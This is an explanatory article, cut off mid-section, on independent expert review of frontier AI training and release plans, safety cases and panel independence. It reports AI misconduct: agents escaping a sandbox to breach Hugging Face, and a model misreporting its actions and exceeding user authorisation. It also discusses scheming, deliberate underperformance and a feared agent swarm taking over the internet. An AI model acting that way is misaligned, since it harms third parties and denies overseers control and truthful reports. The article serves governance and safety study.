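# Independent expert review of frontier AI development plans, and whether it can halt a project

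## Who decides on a frontier AI project, and what outside review means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the projects to build their successors. A handful of companies run these projects, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each company largely decides for itself what to train next, when its staff may start using the result, and when to release it to the public.

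Independent expert review would add a second judgement, besides the developer's own, of whether a development plan is safe enough. Technical experts whom the developer neither employs nor controls would examine what it intends to do next, what abilities and dangers it expects, and what safeguards it has ready. Governments have used such panels for decades on nuclear and energy projects. The practice has hardly begun in AI, and nobody has settled what should happen when the experts say no and the company still wants to go ahead.

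### From pretraining to release

A frontier model starts with pretraining. The developer collects a huge amount of text, code and images and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model predicts that material well. This occupies a large data centre for weeks or months, so the developer has to commit much of the money to chips, buildings and electricity in advance. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is poor at following instructions or completing tasks.

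In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a high score. Developers use this stage to turn base models into agents, which work through long tasks on their own by running code and operating other software. An agent can do harm even during training, because it acts on the computers around it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company trains frontier models without live internet access, inside isolated environments called sandboxes, because it cannot yet rely on a model's alignment, its disposition to do what its developers intend.

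If the results satisfy the developer, its employees begin using the model for practical work before the final stage, release to customers. Some of that work is AI research, so the model may help build its own successor. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) places some of the most severe risks of losing control in this period of internal use, often long before the public hears of the model.

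Interrupting a training run is technically easy, because developers save copies of the model, known as checkpoints, as they go and can resume from one later. But a stop leaves chips idle and lets competitors gain ground. A run is therefore easiest to refuse before it begins, when the developer can still use the hardware for something else, although even then the company may have led investors to expect a new model. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* notes that each new capability can help to justify a funding round, an infrastructure commitment or a stock-market listing, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list. After pretraining, the developer has spent the money and will want to use the model. Once staff depend on the model, withdrawing it slows the rest of their work. After release, customers depend on it too, and if the developer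 has published the parameters, nobody can recall the copies.

A stop late in this sequence may also let most of the project continue. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had misreported its own actions and gone beyond what users had authorised in internal tests. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning and build later models from it.

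### Who takes the decisions

Typically a developer's research leaders propose a training run, its executives allot the computing power, and its chief executive has the final say among the managers. Developers also have bodies with a safety role. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It says its determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which leaves room for decisions that neither body examines. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose members of the company's board. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) treats the OpenAI committee and the Anthropic trust as independent oversight bodies to which outside evaluators should be able to take serious concerns. Both are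 independent of management up to a point, but they are still part of the developer's own governance structure, and neither is a panel of outside technical experts.

All these people apply rules from a safety framework, a document in which the developer states in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protections it would then need. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Each works roughly as an if-then rule. The developer tests a model for, say, the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. If the result crosses a threshold, the developer holds the model back until suitable safeguards are in place.

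The developer runs the tests, reads the results and can amend the rule. In 2023, for example, Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its safety levels by the time any model reached the third. It later released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections when, according to Obsolete's May 2025 report *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, its definition of the fourth level still fell short of that promise. Anthropic answered that an October 2024 revision had superseded the 2023 text, and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Even if that is right, the company changed a condition it had set for itself and didn't need any outsider's consent. Developers can also tighten their rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described a revision that OpenAI began because a new model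 had come close to the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

These documents set loose terms for external evaluation. Charnock and colleagues found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for it "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible".

### Four activities that go by the name of review

Most outside work on AI safety so far has tested finished or nearly finished models. Evaluators give a model questions and scenarios and study its responses to find out what it can do or whether it misbehaves. OpenAI has supported independent tests before deployment since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, among other things. The findings can inform the decision to release, but it is uncertain how well they apply outside the test, as evaluators acknowledged in NPR's *This is how evaluators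 test if an AI model is safe*. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, said it was very difficult to make sure that results hold in other settings, though he also thought that findings could be very meaningful. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Even a good test of the final model comes after the developer has trained it and perhaps used it for some time.

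An audit covers the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. A narrow audit checks only whether the developer kept its own rules. Illinois's SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues summarise it, requires large developers to hire a third party every year for a check of this kind. An auditor who uses only the developer's rules has to pass a company that complies with a weak framework. This is perhaps partly why Brundage and colleagues also include regulations and industry practice among the standards, though standards for frontier AI are still new.

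An incident investigation traces the causes of something that has gone wrong, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. It can change later plans, but it comes too late to stop the incident.

From here on, "independent expert review" means judging whether a developer should go ahead with a planned step. The model may not exist yet, so the experts have to reason from forecasts of its abilities and the safeguards proposed for it. Test results, audit reports and incident reports are useful evidence, but they can't replace this judgement, because the next training run may be a bad idea even if a model passes its tests and the company follows its framework.

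The nearest equivalent in current practice comes from a developer, OpenAI. Its post of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, holds that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that AI can soon match the rigour of those industries. A safety case would give a review panel something definite to judge, but the panel would have to be set up separately, since the review isn't independent if the company both writes and accepts the case.

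An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. Embedded evaluators might test models, audit practices, investigate incidents or judge plans, but the 2026 arrangements mainly concern the first three.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, when the agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reports that the intrusion took place on 11–13 July, that OpenAI detected it on 19 July and that it was disclosed publicly on 21 July. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that an internal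 team had noticed models reaching the open internet as early as late May, and that OpenAI conceded it could have responded faster to early signals.

Apollo Research argues that a check before public release would have come too late, because the main model involved was an internal research model. A panel that had reviewed the plan for the tests could have asked what would happen if the isolation failed, though it might not have found the weakness. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named two developments that had underscored the growing risks, this incident and early evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" hacking threshold.

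In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. First, AI was increasingly building the next AI, and this process could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand and control the results. Second, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the July incident, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6–12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he now believed that even an extra year or two would be well spent.

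Amodei proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea, and we will do the same". Elon Musk of xAI also agreed with Amodei, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not restrict training or internal use.

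None of them proposed to stop. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and Altman said much the same but acknowledged that safety cases and monitoring have significant costs. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, in the Los Angeles Times, gathered other, less enthusiastic replies. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said that until companies settled and published their measures, independent auditing would remain a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" move. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few powerful companies in one country writing the rules for everyone.

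Both promises led to arrangements with outside organizations. In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes as covering alignment, monitoring and OpenAI's own evaluations. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers said the terms fell well short of employee-like access. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

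Even if OpenAI conceded every point in the dispute over access, that would not give evaluators the power to stop a run. Amodei lists three duties for embedded evaluators: verifying that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess alignment. A developer could let them do all of this and still begin a run they thought unsafe. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in development decisions.

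The main question is under what conditions an expert finding stops a project that its sponsor wants to continue. The sponsor is an AI developer here, and a utility or a government department in the nuclear and energy cases. A developer that agrees with the experts will stop of its own accord, as OpenAI did with the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own staff raised concerns. The hard cases are those in which the sponsor has heard the experts and disagrees. A halt in such a case may be a delay, a suspension or a cancellation, and these differ a good deal in the losses they cause and the harm they prevent.

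## What a panel would examine in a development plan

A developer has to commit to specific expectations in its plan before a panel can check whether they are well founded and object if they are not. A plan that only promises to train a stronger model and release it once it is safe is too vague to check.

### What the developer has to write down

The plan should first state which decision it supports. A developer may want to start a training run, let its staff use the resulting model, or sell it, and an argument good enough for one step can be far too weak for another. Developers do not always say which decision an argument supports. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) could not tell whether Google DeepMind had relied on its published safety argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro in deciding to deploy the model or had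 written it as a research exercise. OpenAI splits the subject between documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models and, in some cases, models in internal use, while its September 2026 guidelines on safety cases cover only reinforcement learning (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). A panel that received only one of these documents would miss part of the project.

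The panel would next examine the abilities the developer expects the model to have. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that a company might have to submit evidence of expected capabilities and risks before a large training run, along with details of its information security and testing plans. A forecast is most useful to the panel if it can turn out wrong. For example, "the model will not complete this class of intrusion without human help" is more useful than "the model will be somewhat better at hacking", which is too vague to fail. If the specific forecast fails, the panel learns how far to trust the developer's next one.

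The plan should cover hazards that the developer's usual categories miss. Google DeepMind's safety framework sets thresholds for misuse, AI research ability and misalignment. Barrett and colleagues observe that this leaves out harm from plain mistakes and from combinations, such as a person misusing a misaligned model. They advise reviewers to write their own list of ways things could go wrong before reading the developer's, because people who read the developer's list first tend to limit their thinking to it.

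The panel has to ask how much the safety argument depends on each safeguard at the stage under review. OpenAI says that it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls once a model has wider access. If so, a panel reviewing a training run should spend most of its time on containment and give little weight to the previous model's good behaviour. The panel should assess security against theft separately. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND, a research organisation, and wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached the third level, at which it could probably hold off criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. If a model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, the plan should specify which level the company will reach by the time the model exists.

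The plan also needs stopping conditions. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, the company expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Outsiders could check whether the teams followed this rule. The rule also tells teams to pause if they are still unsure, a case that most promises to stop "if necessary" don't address.

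Finally, the plan should say when its argument would stop being valid. Google DeepMind's published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro relies on the assumption that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will too. Barrett and colleagues object that the developer is meanwhile working to strengthen some of the abilities that would invalidate the argument. For example, situational awareness, a model's grasp of what it is and its circumstances, makes a product both better and riskier. They therefore want the developer to state which observations would invalidate the argument.

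### The safety case and its parts

A safety case presents this material as an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties that argument to the deployment of a system in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) also applies the idea to development, which it defines as designing, training and fine-tuning a system and applying safeguards to it. This wider scope matters for a panel reviewing development plans, because a case for deployment alone would reach the panel after the training run was over.

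At the top of a safety case is a claim, such as that no agent will reach the live internet during a given training run. The argument is the reasoning that supports the claim. The developer might argue that every connection out of the data centre passes through one gateway and that the gateway blocks them all. The evidence supports each step of the argument, and might include an inspection of the network and a record of a testing team's failed attempts to reach the internet.

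Suppose a panel member notices that the testing team worked on last month's configuration. Safety engineers call this a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. The developer can remove the defeater by repeating the tests, or leave it in place, estimate how much risk it adds, and explain why that risk is acceptable. The safety case is worthless if the developer only lists the doubt and carries on.

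A safety case requires the developer to write down why its evidence shows that the model is safe, so a reviewer can challenge the reasoning. In an ordinary test report, the developer can list results and leave readers to infer safety. A safety case does not by itself guarantee sound reasoning, because the company chooses the claim, selects the evidence and usually wants to conclude that the model is safe. Barrett and colleagues warn that a safety case helps people understand a risk only if the organisation uses it for that purpose, rather than treating it as paperwork to hand in.

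### Six reviewers and Google DeepMind's safety case

The argument that Barrett and colleagues reviewed is a good test of what outsiders can do with such a document. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They made no claim about whether the model had such aims. They claimed only that it lacked the ability to act on them with severe results, which spared them the harder task of proving alignment. Stripped down, the argument runs:

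1. If a misaligned model can cause severe harm by scheming, it has both top human-level stealth and sufficient situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The argument is valid in this form, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to find fault with a premise or the terms. Google DeepMind supported the first premise with published literature and its own threat analysis, and the second with tests on tasks meant to stand in for the real abilities.

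Six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months on the safety case, or roughly four person-months in total. Their combined expertise covered system safety, AI governance, machine learning and model evaluation, though some had never worked on one before. They had little contact with the developer, which clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which the six reviewers regard as the closest comparable work, involved more contact.

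The reviewers first read up on the method. Each then read the case alone and noted concerns, so that no one's first impression would influence the others. Next they checked the case's scope, purpose and logic, and built their own model of the system it described. They brainstormed ways a model in internal use might do severe harm and worked out four of them in detail. Separate groups weighed the test evidence and looked for counterexamples to the theory behind it. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case did not justify deployment. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, because the developer had already looked for reasons to think it was safe. They took this technique from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson.

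The reviewers found several problems before they reached the premises. The case did not define "severe harm." Google DeepMind had said in other work that society, not the company, should judge which harms are severe. That is a respectable view, but it gives reviewers no standard to apply, so the team had to supply its own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The developer had also published no model of the system, so the reviewers could not tell whether the claim covered only the bare language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. "Internal deployment" was unclear too. It might mean use by a few research teams or across a company with about 185,000 employees that runs Search, Android and Chrome. The reviewers, like car makers, judged how rigorous the case needed to be by the severity of the harm, the exposure to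 it and the chance of controlling it. If the whole company used the system, the exposure could be very high.

They cited two accidents against the first premise. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed erroneous code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In each case, a single change went through a privileged channel and the ordinary controls failed, without anyone needing exceptional stealth. This is evidence against Google DeepMind's supporting claim that humans under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm.

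These examples are not decisive. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold, and both events were honest mistakes, whereas the first premise concerns deliberate, covert action. But the premise had little support to begin with. Google DeepMind had described its support as threat modelling and examples, yet the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with human employees. The accidents are enough to show that the company needs to argue for the premise, which it has not done.

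The second premise depends on tests, so the reviewers asked how much a test result should change anyone's confidence in a claim. The standard measure is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. As an invented example, suppose a model without some dangerous ability fails a test 95 times in 100, and a model with it fails 5 times in 100. A failure then multiplies the odds that the ability is absent by 19. But if the test resembles real work so poorly that a model with the ability would still fail 80 times in 100, a failure multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. Someone who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that the ability was absent would then put it at about 54 per cent.

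The reviewers gave their verdicts in words rather than publishing such figures, because the inputs would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped. The tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on these tasks. They only weakly supported the claim the argument depends on, that the model lacked these abilities in deployment. One reason for the weaker support was that Google DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

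The other counter-cases concerned more than the tests. One was an objection to comparing AI systems with employees, since AI systems work faster and at larger scale, their errors are more alike, and they may produce more than people can check. Another was that testing a product is never enough in aviation or nuclear power, where the builder must also show that its processes and organisation are sound. If that is right, a panel has to examine the company as well as the model.

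Barrett and colleagues say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not peculiar to Google DeepMind, whose case they call unusually explicit. They acknowledge that they held the document to the standard for a deployment decision, although it may have been research, and that their verdicts on the evidence are not probabilities that the claims are true. They completed only one round of criticism, with no reply or revision, and they leave open whether a faster review could work. They also note that the company may have done some of the missing analysis without publishing it. They write that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before spending more time on it.

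### A panel that grades companies

The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, resembles this kind of review but differs from it in almost every respect that matters for stopping a project. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Summer edition published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers assigned the grades, based largely on public policies, research and company disclosures, supplemented by a questionnaire. Five of the companies completed the questionnaire, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. The panel does have expertise. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Sharon Li, who studies safe and reliable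 AI at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, as a member.

One of the six categories, existential safety, concerns the danger that advanced AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Axios notes that this was the weakest category across the industry. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI also received poor marks in the previous edition. Companies' silence may have lowered some of the marks, since reviewers can hardly give credit for plans they have not seen, but it cannot explain all of them, because Meta and Z.ai answered the questionnaire and still failed.

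These grades are evidence that the leading companies have not convinced informed outsiders that they could control much more powerful systems, but they give little help in judging a particular plan. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. Averaging also makes the grades less useful to a panel. Anthropic's overall C+ included a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety. That average may help a customer choose a supplier, but when a panel is deciding whether a training run should start, candour cannot make up for a missing safeguard. The six DeepMind reviewers, who had one document and one claim to examine, could at least say which step of the argument had failed and what the developer would have to supply to repair it.

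### Not shown to be safe, and shown to be unsafe

The DeepMind reviewers found that the company had not shown its model to be safe enough for a high-stakes deployment, but they did not find that the model was dangerous. People often confuse these two findings in conversation, and in a review with power over a project, the difference could decide the outcome.

Suppose everyone accepts a ceiling of one in 10,000 on the risk that a training run leads to catastrophe, but the panel can conclude from the evidence only that the risk is between one in a million and one in 100. Whether the run goes ahead then depends on the panel's terms of reference, the document that sets its task and powers. If the terms bar the run unless the panel finds the risk to be below the ceiling, it cannot begin, because the panel cannot rule out one in 100. If they allow the run unless the panel finds the risk to be above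 the ceiling, it can go ahead, because the panel cannot rule out one in a million either. Real panels will seldom be able to give figures like these, but the less they know, the more often the outcome will depend on the wording of their terms.

Belfield puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the run should not take place unless regulators can be assured that the risks are low enough. There are good reasons for this. The developer knows most about the system, chose to create the risk and expects to profit from it. If the panel had to prove danger, a developer could improve its chances of approval by testing less. The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complained that OpenAI started from the assumption that its reinforcement learning must go ahead and that it would try to minimise incidents. He thought a company should first be able to guarantee that it would not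 interfere with other people's systems, and that any difficulty in giving this guarantee was the company's problem.

Nobody can prove the absence of every danger. The method the DeepMind reviewers used, called Assurance 2.0, aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Applied strictly to a new kind of AI system, this might stop every plan, including plans for safety research. A rule that puts the burden on the developer must therefore set a standard of proof, which should depend on the worst that could happen. Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction in replying to Heelan. Some interference is tolerable if the company can easily pay for the possible damage and does pay, but the case is very different if the damage has no limit.

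Companies' own safety policies mostly split the burden of proof. An edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that compared three of these policies found conditions for halting development as well as deployment. Under these if-then rules, the company presumes that the model is safe enough until a test result crosses a threshold, and only then has to show that its protections are adequate. This is a sensible way to save effort as long as the tests are good. If they are as weak as the evidence in the DeepMind review, a dangerous model might never cross the threshold, and its developer would never have to show that its protections are adequate.

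The terms of reference therefore have to specify which finding stops the project and what standard of proof it requires. They should also specify what happens when the panel cannot judge a plan because the developer has left something out. The DeepMind reviewers filled such gaps themselves, which took time and meant they were partly reviewing their own case. A panel with authority could instead return the plan as incomplete and delay the proposed step until the developer completed it. Without that option, the developer can benefit from its omissions, because the panel cannot show that an undescribed system is dangerous. A strict rule may also stop a project that would have done no harm, and that error has to be weighed against allowing a harmful project to proceed.

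### Proposals for assessment before training

Under Belfield's scheme, companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, possibly a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and independent assessors might comment on the assessment or carry it out. Eventually regulators might have to approve each run in advance, as they do for some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches. He would apply the rules only above a certain amount of computing power, because governments can measure it before training but often cannot measure a model's abilities until afterwards. The threshold in use when he wrote was 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

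In 2024 he thought the extra burden would be small, because companies already assess risks when they plan a run, and only a few could carry out such runs, once or twice a year. By September 2026 OpenAI was ready to consider GPT-6.1 Astra for release within a month of its predecessor, and it hoped to build later models from the same base. A rule that counts only the computing power used for a new base model could miss these later runs, where agents do much of their acting. If every run were reviewed, each review would need to take far less than three months.

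Developers had begun to promise written arguments of their own. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Internal councils at Google DeepMind were to approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold.

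OpenAI went further in its September 2026 post, which sets out what the safety documentation for a reinforcement learning run should contain and who should approve it. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's (卜淑情) summary for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the documentation should cover three technical areas. Under alignment, the developer looks for flawed training tasks that would reward a model for cheating, and tracks whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. The Indian Express adds that OpenAI wants thresholds at which such recognition would block progress. Under containment, the developer attacks its own isolated environments to find weaknesses and keeps tamper-proof records of what agents did. Under monitoring, it sets a time limit for answering priority alerts, and the run pauses automatically if nobody responds.

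After the training team writes its case, a different team member writes a dissent report, which looks for weaknesses in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the responsible head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run alone. The company must have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on the case if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate it. Auditors must have enough access to check that the case is sound. According to Bu, OpenAI was already implementing these recommendations internally.

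On paper, OpenAI has adopted much of what a review panel would want. The dissent report resembles the DeepMind reviewers' counter-cases, and the individual vetoes let a single unconvinced leader stop a run. But the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for the company. A chief scientist who has promised the board a new model is poorly placed to reject the argument for training it. Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes as well. He also doubted that meeting every item would give a company a sufficient safety case for a very advanced system. He was wary of listing risks one by one, which is a fair worry because a list can cover each of its risks fully and still omit the one that causes harm.

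By November some outsiders were helping to test OpenAI's arguments. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its first outside assessments would complement its safety cases. A team of six from Apollo Research was to spend four months on four claims: that training had not given models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, that demanding tests did not bring out such behaviour, that models had not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence could refute each of these claims, but they mostly concern what models have done so far. Even if Apollo confirmed all four, the next, more capable model might behave differently.

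### Judging a model before it exists

Critics of assessment before training can generalize this last point and argue that if nobody knows what a model will be able to do until after training, both the developer's forecast and the panel's verdict are guesswork. Even supporters concede part of this. Belfield says that people often learn of an AI system's capabilities only after training or even deployment, and OpenAI attributes its doubts about rigorous safety cases to the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

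The usual reply is to review in stages. The panel can approve a limited amount of training rather than a whole project on the strength of a forecast. The developer then tests the model, and the panel compares the results with what the plan predicted. The start of the next stage is a hold point, which means work cannot continue until the panel completes that review. If the model turns out as expected, the panel has some reason to trust the forecast for the next stage. If it is much more capable than expected, the original argument no longer holds and the developer has to write a new one.

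OpenAI voluntarily did something similar in August 2026. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it carried out smaller training runs and evaluations, which it said were meant to assess the model's behaviour and validate its safeguards. Help Net Security reports that the company also wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding. No outside panel judged whether that evidence was sufficient, but the episode shows that a developer can divide a frontier project into steps and learn from the small ones before committing to the large one.

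Staged review has weaknesses. A small run may not reveal an ability that appears only in a large one. An agent can do damage during a stage, before anyone reviews the results, so the first approval has to depend on containment that would hold even if the forecast were badly wrong. Tests between stages can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in new ways that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

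Staging succeeded here in that few people had access when the failures appeared, but the model had passed through the earlier stage with its faults undetected. Staging means the panel has to predict only the next step rather than the entire project, and for many steps that will be enough. Where it is not enough, the objection about unknown capabilities becomes an argument about the burden of proof. If neither the developer nor the panel can say what a much larger run would produce, the panel must refuse the run if its terms require proof of safety, and allow it if they require proof of danger.

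## How a panel is chosen and kept independent

When the evidence is inconclusive, a panel's verdict depends partly on who its members are. A developer that can pick them has a good chance of finding people who will interpret such evidence in its favor, even if it never tries to influence them afterwards.

### The parts of independence

A panel's independence is easier to judge by asking five separate questions: who appoints the members, who pays them, who can dismiss them, who controls what they publish, and what they stand to gain or lose from the result. A panel can be independent in some of these respects and not in others. Payment does much less harm to independence when the payer can't punish the people it pays. US federal judges, for instance, are paid by the government but often rule against it. They can do so because the government can't cut their salaries and can remove them only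 by impeachment.

The outside evaluators of 2026 are independent in some respects but not others. METR took no payment for its investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, but it could do the work only because OpenAI gave it access. Apollo Research will publish its own reports on OpenAI. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo therefore controls its conclusions but has less control over the evidence it can publish, and readers who can't see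 that evidence have to rely more on Apollo's independence in other respects.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture provides less financial independence. Anthropic is embedding staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and pays for their work directly. NPR reports that Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies under a separate business relationship, and that the two firms' press releases did not address the potential conflict. An unfavourable report could put Accenture's income from both arrangements at risk, though the evaluators may still do honest work.

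*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, proposes that, at a minimum, evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Frontier companies should not own or govern them or have other significant commercial business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture's other work for Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the limit on other business. The letter allows ordinary fees, but even a fixed fee can influence an evaluator if the company decides whether to hire it again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unflattering report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test, which outsiders pass only if they are neither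 paid by the organisation nor answerable to it, even when they work in its building.

METR uses a more general test. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, as quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), staff should write down every potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would trust the assessment materially less. This can catch conflicts that no specific rule covers, but its weakness is that METR itself judges what the outsider would think.

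### The 1999 review of the Brookhaven collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Letters in *Scientific American* and alarming newspaper stories had suggested that it might destroy the Earth. The laboratory's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to review the question: Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Frank Wilczek of the Institute for Advanced Study.

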